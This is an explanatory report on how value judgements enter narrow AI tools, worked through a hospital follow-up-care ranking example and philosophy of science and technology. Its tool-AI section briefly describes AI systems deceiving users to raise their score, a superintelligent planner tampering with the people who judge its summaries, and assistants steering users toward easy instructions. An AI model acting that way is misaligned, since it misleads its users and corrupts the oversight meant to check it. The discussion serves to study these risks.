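# Value judgements in narrow AI systems: task definition, labelling and evaluation

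## What is a narrow AI tool, and what would make it value-laden?

A narrow AI system is built and deployed for a single bounded task or professional domain, such as grading retinal scans or scoring loan applications. A general-purpose system, such as an assistant that runs on a large language model, is meant for open-ended use across many tasks and settings. The international vocabulary standard for the field, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), also uses the terms "general" and "narrow" AI, in place of the older "strong" and "weak" AI.

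The makers of a general-purpose assistant have to decide how it will respond when a user asks about abortion, and people disagree morally about the right response. Users don't ask a scan grader such questions, but whether it avoids moral disagreement depends on what it would mean for a tool to have values in it. Philosophers of science have worked on a closely related question for decades, under the heading of "value-laden" research. Here, a value judgement is a judgement about what is good, fair, important or worth risking, as opposed to what is the case.

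An AI tool can be narrow because its model can do only one task or because its users are allowed to use it for only one. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* discusses a 1989 neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits. The model itself is narrow, since it takes an image of 16 by 16 pixels and can return only a digit from 0 to 9. Its training data were narrow too. The digits came from zip codes on mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and the developers attributed some of the program's failures to writing styles missing from that set. A hospital that allows staff to use a large language model only for summarising discharge letters also has a narrow tool, but the underlying model can do other tasks, and a change of settings could remove the restriction.

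### A follow-up-care tool from aim to use

Imagine a hospital that discharges a thousand patients a month and has enough nurses to phone or visit sixty of them in the following weeks. The managers want a tool to pick the sixty, so that the nurses' time goes to the patients who need it most.

The hospital's records have no column for "need", so the developers must choose a target variable, the quantity or category that the model will predict. They could choose emergency readmission within thirty days, the cost of the patient's care over the coming year, or the number of chronic conditions that get worse. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. In this example, they choose readmission.

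Next, the developers gather data on past patients. Each patient has a set of features, x (age, diagnoses, medicines, earlier admissions), and a label, y, which is the answer for that example. The label is 1 if the patient came back as an emergency within thirty days and 0 if not. Someone has to decide how to label a patient who died at home on the ninth day, or one who went to a different hospital. If nobody considers these cases, both will probably be labelled 0. The labels that the team treats as correct make up the ground truth.

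Then comes training. A learning algorithm looks for a function f that turns a patient's features into a score between 0 and 1. It adjusts f step by step to make the average loss over the n training patients small:

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

L is the loss function, a rule that sets how heavily each kind of error counts. Engineers call this kind of training supervised learning because every training example comes with its answer. The result is the trained model. People use "algorithm" for both the learning procedure and the trained model, but Sterkenburg carefully distinguishes them. The learning algorithm may be a standard procedure that thousands of other projects use, while the trained model is specific to this hospital's records.

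To decide whether a score of 0.31 leads to a phone call, the developers also need a threshold, the score at which the output changes from no to yes. They could set it so that sixty patients are above it each month, or set it at 0.2 and ask the managers for more nurses. The ISO/IEC standard puts prediction, decision and action under separate headings, and the threshold turns this tool's prediction into a decision.

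The team evaluates the model on patients whose records it kept out of the training. Suppose that 120 out of 1,000 such patients were readmitted, and that the tool flagged 60 patients, including 30 of the 120. Half the flags were right, and the tool caught a quarter of the readmissions. The team has to decide whether that is good enough. If it is, the tool goes into use, and a list appears on a nurse's screen each morning. Hospital policy determines whether the nurse may depart from the list and whether patients ever learn that it exists. In ISO/IEC's life cycle, monitoring, re-evaluation and retirement are still to come.

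### Epistemic and non-epistemic values

Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* uses a working definition of values as desirable things, or people's beliefs and attitudes about them. Philosophers of science divide values into epistemic and non-epistemic. Epistemic values, which some authors call "cognitive", are considerations that these philosophers take to indicate truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists predictive accuracy, scope, unification, explanatory power, simplicity and coherence with other accepted theories. Non-epistemic or "contextual" values are moral, personal, social, political and cultural, such as pleasure, justice, equality and the conservation of nature. For a hospital tool, they would also include cost and convenience.

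Epistemic values can conflict with each other. In the encyclopedia's example, a researcher fitting a curve to data can choose a complicated function that passes close to the points or a simpler one that misses them by more. Choosing between them takes judgement, but philosophers mostly regard this sort of judgement as harmless to objectivity, because fit and simplicity both concern getting the matter right.

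The hospital's developers might face a similar choice between a model with four hundred features and a model with seven that fits the old records slightly worse. If they choose the smaller model because they expect it to work better on new patients, their reason is epistemic. They might also choose it because a nurse can check seven items by hand and explain them to a patient's family, which is a non-epistemic reason. The philosopher Helen Longino has argued that the supposedly epistemic values have political content, so the two kinds of reason may be harder to separate than this example implies. The distinction is still useful for sorting the reasons developers give.

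Scholars have long disputed where values may properly enter research. The encyclopedia distinguishes four stages, following a division that goes back to Max Weber: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and applying the results. Hardly anyone denies that non-epistemic values influence the first and last stages. The dispute is over the middle two, which the value-free ideal would reserve for epistemic values. According to Elliott, most scholars who work on the subject no longer think this ideal is tenable. Their conclusion concerns how scientists ought to reason and does not automatically apply to engineers building a hospital tool, but the dispute takes a similar form there. Deciding that follow-up care was worth a tool clearly involved values. The role of values is harder to settle in the middle stages, when the engineers choose labels, loss functions and thresholds.

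### Four ways for a choice to be value-laden

People who disagree about whether a technical choice is value-laden can mean different things by the word. *On "Value-Laden" Science* (Ward 2021) distinguishes four relations that a value can have to a choice, and Ward's later handbook chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, illustrates each of them. The choice of readmission as the hospital's target variable can serve as an example of all four.

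Values can be causes of a choice. Suppose a regulator, out of concern for patients, has fined hospitals for readmissions for years, and this hospital has therefore kept excellent readmission records. An engineer who has never heard of the fines picks readmission because the records are so good. The regulator's concern has influenced the choice, though the engineer never thought about it. Ward's real example is the guidance on sex as a biological variable that the US National Institutes of Health adopted in 2015 out of concern that females were being excluded from biomedical research. The guidance has since shaped the study designs of many scientists who did not share that concern or know about it.

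"Values" can also mean the goods that a choice affects, such as health or community. If readmission and yearly cost pick out different patients, then the choice between them changes who gets a nurse's call and may affect someone's health. *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* uses a working definition of this kind, in which judgements are value-laden when they have ethically or socially important consequences. This definition is sensible for a regulator deciding which judgements to examine.

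The other two relations concern reasons. A motivating reason is the one for which a person actually made a choice. A justifying reason supports the choice, whether or not anybody acted on it. Sterkenburg repeats Ward's example of a politician who votes to expand healthcare benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company and wants the money. The inequalities that the expansion would redress still justify the vote, and he may well cite them. Likewise, our engineer may have chosen readmission to please the finance director. If anything justifies that choice, it is that an emergency return is dangerous for a frail patient and a nurse's call can sometimes prevent it.

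The four senses can overlap, and Ward does not claim they are exhaustive. They also leave some philosophical questions open, such as whether motivating reasons are a kind of cause. Eric Winsberg, who approaches the subject through decision theory, rejects the account as too psychological and wants a more logical notion of value. Sterkenburg notes this objection but still uses the taxonomy, applying it to the choices of human engineers because it is unclear what a choice by the algorithm would be.

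### Why the question is about reasons

In the two causal senses, it is nearly trivial that a deployed tool is value-laden. Ward's argument, as Sterkenburg reports it, covers choices whose errors would have practical consequences outside science. If values influenced the decision to start a project, they causally influenced everything that followed in it. It is also "basically tautological" that such choices affect goods in the world. Sterkenburg extends the argument to machine learning, where a project typically begins with a real-world problem and ends with real-world consequences. Only algorithms imagined in pure academic abstraction would be exempt.

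The hospital shows how little work these senses do. Training often starts from random numbers, and a different starting number might move a few borderline patients across the threshold. The choice of starting number therefore affects people's health. Or suppose an engineer finds that one ward recorded weights in pounds while the others used kilograms, and converts them. That correction is downstream of the managers' wish to help patients, and it changes who gets a call. In both causal senses it is value-laden. Yet no moral disagreement could arise over whether the ward's scales showed pounds. A test that the conversion of pounds to kilograms fails is not going to separate the choices that professional knowledge can settle from the ones that it can't. (It remains worth finding out which particular values shaped which particular choice, as both Ward and Sterkenburg allow. That is a historical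 inquiry into one tool, and the answer will differ from hospital to hospital.)

In this report, a choice is value-laden if evidence alone does not settle it and values supply part of the reason for it. The reasons that justify a choice matter more than the motives behind it when strangers have to live with the result. Whatever the engineer's private motives, the patient who got no call is owed an explanation of why readmission was the right thing to predict. Ward similarly holds that the argument from inductive risk, the best-known argument in this literature, makes most sense as a claim about what is needed to justify a choice. That argument starts from the harm that a wrong conclusion can do.

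Suppose two trained models do equally well on the held-back patients but flag different people, and the team tosses a coin to choose between them. Philosophers call this way of removing values from the choice the randomizer reply, and Ward shows that its success depends on what "value-laden" means. Patients' health is still at stake whichever model the team uses. The coin does remove values from the team's motives for taking model A over model B, even if the team had practical motives for tossing it. Ward thinks that the reply removes values from the justification only by giving up on justification altogether, because someone who chooses at random has declined to defend the result. A hospital could perhaps tell a family that it chose at random between two equally good models, but it could hardly say the same about choosing whether to predict readmission or cost.

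### Biddle's six stages

The most convenient map of where such choices arise comes from Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, an article about tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Biddle argues that the design of machine-learning systems calls for human decisions with trade-offs that reflect values. Sterkenburg quotes his list of stages, which runs as follows, with the follow-up tool filled in as illustration:

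1. Identifying and framing the problem: whether the hospital wants fewer readmissions or better health for its sickest patients.
2. Decisions about data and about what the model should be competent at: whose records go in, and for which patients the tool has to work.
3. Algorithm design, accuracy and explainability: four hundred features or seven.
4. Algorithm design, conceptions of fairness: whether, for example, the tool should miss equal shares of the needy patients in each ethnic group.
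5. Algorithm design, choice of outputs: a bare yes or no, a score, or a band such as "high risk".
6. Deployment decisions about transparency and opacity: what nurses and patients get to know about the workings of the tool.

The fit with the hospital's stages is loose. Labels have no entry of their own, and Sterkenburg points out that Biddle does not discuss the choice of loss function and that his "algorithm" sometimes means the learning algorithm and sometimes the trained model. The difference matters particularly for fairness, because a team can check a trained model for fairness or build a fairness criterion into the training. "Reflect values" could also have any of Ward's four senses. If it means only that the choices have causes and effects that people care about, it is true of all six stages, and of the pounds and kilograms as well. The stronger reading, that values must supply part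 of the justification, could be true of some stages and not others.

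## Why expect narrow tools to avoid moral disagreement?

The hospital's engineers might find it absurd to say that their follow-up-care tool raises the same moral disputes as a chatbot, since it prints sixty names a month. Their objection could be any of three claims. The safety claim is that a program with one small job is less likely than a general-purpose system to pursue goals that nobody wanted. The scope claim is that the makers of such a program needn't settle whose values should govern every conversation with every user. The neutrality claim, which is much bolder, is that building the program involves no value judgements at all.

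These claims are easy to confuse because "narrow AI has no values problem" could express any of them, but the arguments behind them are quite different. Most writers who recommend "tool AI" are defending the safety claim. The scope claim draws support from work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human values. Neither literature offers much support for the neutrality claim.

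### Tools, agents and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In the part reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

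In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool shows a person the calculation, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in most or all modern software, and so could always choose to display the result. IBM's Watson spoke its answers aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well have listed its top candidates with a score for each. He wanted to avoid programs that deceive their users because deception raises their score. Nothing in Google Maps' instructions concerns getting the driver to accept a route, so tricking the driver would not raise its score.

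A tool in this sense need not be narrow. Karnofsky mainly argued that even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do virtually any task, could run as a tool. A robot vacuum cleaner is narrow but is not a tool in this sense, because it acts without asking anyone. The hospital's program is narrow, and it is also a tool because it prints a list and a nurse decides whether to call.

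*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applied a similar idea to the whole of advanced AI. Drexler proposed picturing it as a collection of services that perform tasks, instead of one mind-like agent. He called the end point comprehensive AI services. The collection becomes comprehensive because one of the services develops new ones, so people who want another task automated can have a product made for it. Some products may be agents, but progress doesn't depend on them. Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that might one day far exceed human ability. Wide knowledge of the world can improve a translation system, but its task is still only to translate.

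Drexler also addressed the worry about deception. If developers reward an advice system for how well things turn out, it can gain by manipulating which advice people take. Developers can avoid creating this incentive by having the system score each option on what would happen *if* the client chose it. But Drexler said that services mitigate the problem of controlling AGI without solving it, and that they could empower bad actors or help somebody build the dangerous kind of agent.

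More recently, tool AI has become part of a political programme. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told an audience in Lisbon in November 2024 that tool AI could bring about an inspiring future without AGI, which he called "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" (Nextgov, *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, 2024). His colleague Anthony Aguirre set out the programme more fully in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, arguing that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until their makers can guarantee that the systems are secure. In an interview with TWiT, he described autonomy as the ability to pursue goals independently and said that only humans had so far combined the three properties.

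Aguirre defines tool AI as AI that people can control and use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement. Because control is part of the definition, it leaves open whether useful systems will be controllable. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that people can get almost everything they want from controllable systems, and that such systems are "probably, in principle" manageable. A program that ranks discharged patients has very little of the generality or autonomy that worries him.

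Critics of the 2012 proposal doubted that a very capable tool would stay a tool. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) reclassified the idea as a "planning Oracle", a question-answering AI that proposes plans, although Karnofsky had insisted that his tool was something different. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) pointed out that a superintelligent planner's best plan would probably be a long series of emails, payments and computer commands that no reader could judge. People would have to rely on a summary, so somebody would have to specify what makes a summary good. If the rule were "people in the future would agree that the summary was good", the top plan might tamper with those people. Armstrong concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent. But he was discussing a superintelligence. He granted that tools work very well for finding a route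 between towns, and a nurse can likewise read a list of sixty names without worrying about being manipulated.

A more practical objection, raised by several commenters on the repost of Karnofsky's argument, is that people turn tools into agents. They cited autopilots, trading algorithms and self-driving cars, where a human who has to approve each step is too slow. One wrote a mock program that calculates how to bring about peace on earth but displays only a prompt to press Enter, with bad results. Developers of general-purpose systems have since moved in the direction the commenters expected. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from static, task-specific models to agents that break up a task, divide the work and act.

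The hospital could do the same on a small scale by letting its software book the nurses' calls. The software would then be an agent by Karnofsky's definition, but it could only book calls. The safety of a narrow tool therefore seems to depend more on how little it can do than on whether a person triggers its actions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why a narrow task helps. It argues that most existing AI systems do a limited amount of computation and stop when they have an answer or run out of time. It counts theorem provers, robot vacuums and self-driving cars among these, though we may be tempted to call them agents. Such systems have no representation of their own existence in the world, so they can't prefer to stay switched on or to gain control of more of their surroundings.

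It is harder to give a general-purpose system this property. Suppose an assistant's reward is R(s, c), where s is the state of the world and c is the current context, such as the user's latest instruction. Within any one context, the assistant works like a tool for that job. Over T steps, however, its total reward is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

and the assistant can raise this total by steering the user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. They sketch a remedy in which the system has no preference between one sequence of contexts and another, but they say that it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale. A program that only ranks patients has a single context, so it has no easier one to steer towards.

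The safety claim therefore looks sound for the hospital's tool, though it is weaker for a tool that runs on a general model with abilities beyond its task. It does not show that the tool does its job fairly, and somebody still has to choose P, the parameter that the calculation maximises. This hardly matters with Google Maps, because the driver who sees the route will also sit in the traffic and can ask for a different route. At the hospital, the nurse sees the list, but the patient in sixty-first place does not see it and cannot adjust it.

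### Whose values should a general-purpose system follow?

The scope claim starts from a problem that the makers of general-purpose systems can't avoid. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) asks which values an AI system should embody, and who has the right to decide, when people disagree about what is valuable.

One common proposal is to make a system follow its user's instructions, but it might take them too literally, as happened with King Midas's wish. Others aim at the user's real intentions or preferences. But people's wishes can be misinformed, irrational or cruel, and a system that served them faithfully would then make matters worse. These proposals also mostly assume one system with one user. When a system affects many people, some researchers would combine everyone's preferences using a method from social choice theory, the study of voting and collective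 decisions. Yudkowsky instead proposed working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together".

Gabriel and Ghazavi think these proposals leave out an important part of the problem. People hold different reasonable moral views, and evidence and argument are unlikely to persuade everyone to accept a single theory. Society has to agree on principles for AI if no group is to impose its views on the rest. An assistant that answers questions about religion, war and child-rearing in dozens of countries needs a great deal of such agreement.

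Building a narrow tool takes far less moral agreement than building a general-purpose system. The hospital's team can disagree about abortion, assisted dying and the existence of God and still build the tool together, because none of the tool's outputs depends on the answers. This is an advantage even if the tool isn't neutral.

A narrow task can still raise disputed moral questions. Gabriel and Ghazavi use the self-driving car, which has one job, as an example of a system into which designers can load a rich set of values. They also discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the moral intuitions of millions of people about the trade-offs such cars might face. Respondents tended to favour saving many lives over few, but their answers were otherwise noisy and differed between cultures. For example, respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to people of high status.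 Gabriel and Ghazavi doubt that a survey can settle such questions, since many people may hold a view that is hard to defend.

### Norms fitted to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a way to reduce the problem. They argue that each AI system should follow normative standards appropriate to its social role, rather than maximise the satisfaction of its user's preferences or humanity's combined preferences. On this view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which includes respecting its user's values and perhaps refusing requests to harm others.

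They also argue that developers already do something like this. When companies pay people to compare a language model's answers, the raters usually judge how well an answer follows the instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than report what they themselves want from life. These are judgements about whether something is good of its kind, and two people can agree on what makes a good summary while disagreeing about much else.

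Within a narrow context, people can often weigh several values on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the examples of buying groceries (quality against cost), planning a trip (time against comfort) and solving maths homework (correctness against verbosity). A single numerical reward can represent what people want in such cases. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues limit this claim to relatively narrow contexts "without sharp practical or moral dilemmas". Their wording allows for narrow contexts that do contain such dilemmas, and they don't claim that a single reward would be adequate there.

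Zeng and colleagues likewise think that no universal set of values can meet the ethical requirements of every application. They sort values into those that all people share, those of a nation or industry, and those of a single organisation, with the broader levels constraining the narrower. They write about systems of language-model agents, but the scheme fits the hospital quite well. A prohibition on racial discrimination would apply to any tool. A publicly funded health service and a private insurer might reasonably expect different things from a follow-up list, and one hospital might have promised its local community that it would look after dialysis patients first.

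This supports the scope claim, and it also counts against neutrality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that, for narrow systems, their approach requires "task-specific determination of appropriate normative criteria", so somebody must still decide what counts as doing the task well. For a car, legislators have already set many of these criteria, but there is no equivalent of the highway code for phoning discharged patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a system's stakeholders to negotiate its standards, which would make little sense if the matter were purely technical. The hospital could instead take its criteria from the medical profession, but that would end the disagreement only if the profession had itself agreed on them.

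### Reading digits and sharing out nurses

LeCun and colleagues trained a network on handwritten zip codes, and it was supposed to return the digit that the writer meant. That norm is about as settled as any a machine can have. Postal clerks followed it before neural networks existed, and a socialist and a libertarian can check the network's answers together without quarrelling.

Even here, the neutrality claim is not strictly true. People want the machine to read the digit the writer intended because they want their letters to arrive, and that reason doesn't come from any fact about handwriting. If the machine can pass an unclear digit to a clerk, somebody has to weigh the clerk's time against the nuisance of a misdirected letter. These are value judgements, but hardly anyone would dispute them. The digit reader avoids moral disagreement because people want the same thing from it.

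The norm for the hospital's sixty calls might be that care goes first to those who need it most, and nearly everyone on the staff would agree with that statement. But suppose the hospital has two patients and, unrealistically, knows their exact chances of an emergency readmission. The first has a 60% chance, which a nurse's call would reduce to 55%. The second has a 30% chance, which a call would reduce to 15%. Calling a hundred patients like the first would prevent five readmissions, while calling a hundred like the second would prevent fifteen.

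A nurse who thinks the neediest patient is the one in most danger will phone the first patient, while a colleague who thinks need depends on how much a call can help will phone the second. Someone else might prioritise the first patient because he lives alone and the hospital has let him down before. More data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, since the example already assumes perfect knowledge of the chances. Clinical expertise can supply the percentages but can't determine which of them matters more.

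The tool is safe in Karnofsky's sense whichever ranking the hospital adopts, because it only prints a list. It also avoids the disputes that arise for a general-purpose assistant. So the safety claim holds and the scope claim mostly holds, but the neutrality claim fails. This failure matters more than it did for the digit reader because people disagree about the judgement in question. The makers of a narrow tool face fewer moral questions, but those questions can be as hard as any. Gabriel and Ghazavi name the allocation of healthcare, along with education and credit, as an area where decision-making systems can compound disadvantage and obscure its origins.

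The engineers could reply that the dispute belongs to hospital policy, which the tool merely carries out, since hospitals were rationing scarce care long before they had software. This is largely a fair reply. If the managers have written down that the patients in most danger come first, the engineers can build to that rule, and anyone who objects can complain to the managers. But hospitals may well have left the norm vague. A vague norm can work tolerably among people, even when nurses interpret "need" differently. A program that ranks a thousand patients by one score applies a single interpretation to all of them, and if the managers haven't chosen one, the engineers will, perhaps without noticing.

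Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider what to do when people can't agree on a system's norms. Developers could fall back on the norms that people *would* agree to if they bargained, but this helps little when nobody can tell what the nurses would settle on. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own, as a driver who hates tolls and a driver in a hurry can use different settings on the same map. They consider disagreement more dangerous where a system imposes serious burdens on others. The hospital's tool is closer to this case, because calling one patient means not calling another. The two nurses could each make a list and take thirty calls, but that is also a way of allocating the calls, and the patients left out could fairly ask why.

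## Can a technical design carry values at all?

An engineer could admit that building the follow-up-care tool took several value judgements and still insist that the finished program has no values in it. Philosophers of technology use the name "neutrality thesis" for the view that artefacts, meaning anything people make for a purpose, have no values in themselves. Unlike the neutrality claim in the last section, which was about the work of building, this thesis is about the product. Somebody can use a knife to peel an orange or to commit a murder, and according to the thesis the good or evil belongs to the person, not the knife.

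### Values as human motives

Explicit defences of the thesis are rare. The philosopher Heyndels names one clear exception, a 2014 article by Joseph Pitt called *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, reject the thesis but treat Pitt's article as the best case for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Values are what motivate people to act.
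2. An artefact has no motives.
3. Nobody has an empirical way of finding a value in an artefact, as they could find its height or weight.
4. People bring values to every decision, including decisions about how to make things.
5. So the values belong to the people who make and use an artefact, and the artefact has none.

After training, the hospital's tool is a file of numbers. An inspector could read them all and find no concern for frail patients. The managers had that concern when they asked for the tool, and the nurse may have it when she picks up the phone.

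Pitt's argument depends heavily on step 1. If a value is a motive, then a file of numbers has no values, almost by definition. But motives are only one of the four things Ward found people mean by "value-laden". Someone who calls the choice of readmission value-laden may mean that only values could justify it, and Pitt's argument doesn't address that claim.

Step 4 matters most for narrow tools. Pitt needs it to explain where the values are if they aren't in the artefact, and it commits him to the view that designing is full of values. Pitt is the best-known defender of neutral artefacts, but his argument therefore doesn't support an engineer who claims that building the tool was purely technical.

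### Winner's bridges and the historians

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the best-known argument on the other side in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* He thought that some artefacts, such as nuclear power plants, are political because they require a particular kind of social order, or at least suit one. Others are political because someone chose a detail of their design to bring about a certain social arrangement. That detail then affects everyone who encounters it, whether or not they know why it is there, and it lasts after the builder has died.

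Winner's example of a political detail was the two hundred or so low overpasses on Long Island. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s, supposedly had them made too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers relied on buses, so the bridges would keep them away from the beaches.

The story may not be true. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, where it rests on two conversations. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with a planner who, decades later, noticed how low a bridge looked and went to buy a yardstick. Joerges found no earlier source. He also pointed out that American parkways excluded buses and lorries anyway, with apparently a single exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have let buses in. Other roads and a railway served Long Island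 too, although Moses did block a branch line to Jones Beach. (Joerges was not defending the man, whom he called an undemocratic scoundrel.)

Later measurements made the story somewhat more plausible. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted it. According to History News Network, he compared twenty original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with twenty on other parkways of the time and found that Moses's were substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his eastbound average as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Campanella agreed with Joerges that the ban on buses was ordinary parkway practice and had nothing to do with race. The bridges were unusually low, which fits the engineer's account, but the reason can't be inferred from measurements. History News Network also reproduces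 an email from a critic of Caro, who wrote that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had attributed their height to cost.

Writers on AI still use the example of a bridge too low for buses. Frank and Klincewicz use it in *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics* to illustrate how design decisions put values into technology.

Winner's general point can hold whatever Moses's motives were, because a design can continue to determine who gets access to something even if nobody meant it to. If the bridges were low to save money and a rule kept buses out, their height made no difference while the rule lasted. But an official who wanted to admit buses could have cancelled the rule in an afternoon and would still have had to rebuild two hundred bridges.

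The hospital's tool is easier to change than a bridge, but its design can also outlast the reason for it. Suppose the team chose to predict readmission to please a finance director who has since retired. The list still comes out every morning in the order that suited him, and changing it would mean gathering new labels, then training and testing a new model. Pitt could accept all of this and still say that the wish to please the director was never in the software.

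### Three kinds of bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum left the question of intention mostly aside. In a 1996 article, they examined 17 computer systems from different fields and sorted the biases they found. The summary in AcaWiki's *Bias in Computer Systems* quotes their definition, which calls a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. The discrimination must therefore be unfair as well as systematic. The follow-up tool systematically favours frail patients over healthy ones, and nobody objects to that. To call the tool biased, a critic needs a standard of fairness as well as figures on whom it favours.

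Pre-existing bias comes from outside the system, either from society or from individuals with a large say in the design. For example, if patients without a car have been less likely to come back to the hospital when they fell ill, the old records will make them look healthier than they were, and a model trained on those records will too.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers handle them. Friedman and Nissenbaum discussed airline reservation systems whose screens could show travel agents only a few flights at a time, so the order of the flights mattered a great deal to the airlines. The hospital's software might have a similar bias if it breaks ties for the last places on the list alphabetically by surname, because Mrs Abbott would then get a call ahead of Mr Young every month they tied.

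Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, often because the users or their circumstances have changed. Suppose the hospital merges with one that treats many farm workers, and the tool, built for elderly city patients, ranks the farm workers badly even though its software hasn't changed. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) applies Friedman and Nissenbaum's scheme to machine learning and warns that biases can grow when people's responses feed back into a model. With the follow-up tool, if the nurses' calls keep patients out of hospital, next year's records will show those patients as low risk, and a model retrained on those records may drop similar patients from the list.

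These three kinds are useful because they tell the hospital where to look. The surname rule is a line of code that an engineer can fix before lunch. The merger is a reason to test the tool again on new patients, and no inspection of the old design would have revealed it. (Friedman went on to develop value-sensitive design, which *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes as a method for building chosen values into new technologies.)

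### When a design embodies a value

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes set two main conditions for an artefact to embody a value in *Can Technology Embody Values?*, a 2014 chapter in the same book as Pitt's. The designers must have designed the artefact for that value, and its design must enable it to promote the value when people use it properly. A dike built to keep a village safe meets both conditions.

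The account distinguishes three kinds of value that people tend to confuse. The intended value is the one the designers aimed for, the embodied value is the one they managed to design for, and the realised value is the one that comes about in use. If the village neglects its dike and the sea gets in, the dike embodied safety but did not realise it.

The hospital's managers intended the tool to bring care to the patients who need it most. Whether the tool embodies that value depends on whether it can do so. If the calls go mainly to patients in great danger whom a call can barely help, the two nurses who disagreed about need will also disagree about whether the tool is reaching the right patients. So people have to decide what the value means before they can use the conditions to judge whether the tool embodies it.

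Suppose the tool gives patients who speak little English scores that are too low because their records are sparse. Van de Poel and Kroes's account requires intention, and nobody designed the tool to do this, so on their account it doesn't embody unfairness. Friedman and Nissenbaum would still call it biased. The account describes well what it means to design for a value successfully, but a hospital that used it as a checklist for problems would miss many of them, because many complaints about narrow tools concern harms that nobody wanted.

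### A test for algorithms

Felicitas Kraemer, Kees van Overveld and Martin Peterson proposed a test that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In *Is There an Ethics of Algorithms?* (2011), they call an algorithm value-laden if designers who accept different value judgements would have a rational reason to design it differently, all else being equal.

Their main example is a program that analyses medical images and has to decide whether, for instance, a cell counts as diseased. The image doesn't settle every case, so the designer has to set a threshold. If it is low, the program will mark some healthy cells as diseased (false positives). If it is high, the program will mark some diseased cells as healthy (false negatives). Two designers may agree about the optics, the biology and the error rates at each setting, but still have good reason to choose different thresholds, because one thinks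 missing a disease is far worse than a false alarm and the other worries more about needless treatment. The algorithm is therefore value-laden, even though it only sorts cells.

The test gives sensible results in the hospital example, where a merely causal notion of values did not. Converting one ward's weights from pounds to kilograms doesn't count as value-laden, because colleagues who disagree about who deserves care have no reason to keep the weights in pounds. Choosing between readmission and yearly cost does count, because a person's view of what follow-up care is for gives them a reason to prefer one or the other.

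The test has to be limited to people who share the tool's basic purpose. A saboteur who wanted patients to come to harm would have good reason to leave the weights alone, and if his values counted, every choice would be value-laden again. With this restriction, applying the test is very close to asking whether values are part of the justification for a choice.

Pitt has little reason to object to the test, apart from its name. The test refers to designers, their judgements and their reasons, without implying that the program itself contains anything evaluative.

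### Can code contain a value?

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, raise the neutral side's complaint again for AI in particular, but argue for it differently from Pitt. They think people use "AI" to mean both a computational artefact, made of algorithms, programs and machines, and a sociotechnical system, which also includes the people who design the artefact, supply its data and act on its results.

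Johnson and Verdicchio define a value as something that people regard as important and keep reinterpreting. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when it came to include asking patients' consent to experiments. Code is a string of zeros and ones, which is a different sort of thing, so they argue that nobody can put a value inside it. A sociotechnical system does include values, since it includes people, but Johnson and Verdicchio think that "embedding" is the wrong word even there. People attribute values to a system because of what it does to things they care about.

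Their most persuasive example is a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and technology, shown on a social network. Fewer women than men saw it, because the network sold its advertising space by auction and other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. Somebody who searched the code for hostility to women would have found none, because the unequal result came from the code and the bids together.

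Johnson and Verdicchio's other main example works less well. Some people would say that Israel's Iron Dome anti-missile system embodies the value of defending Israeli lives. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether that value would have left the system if Hamas found a tactic that got missiles through. But van de Poel and Kroes can answer that the system would still embody the value and would only have stopped realising it.

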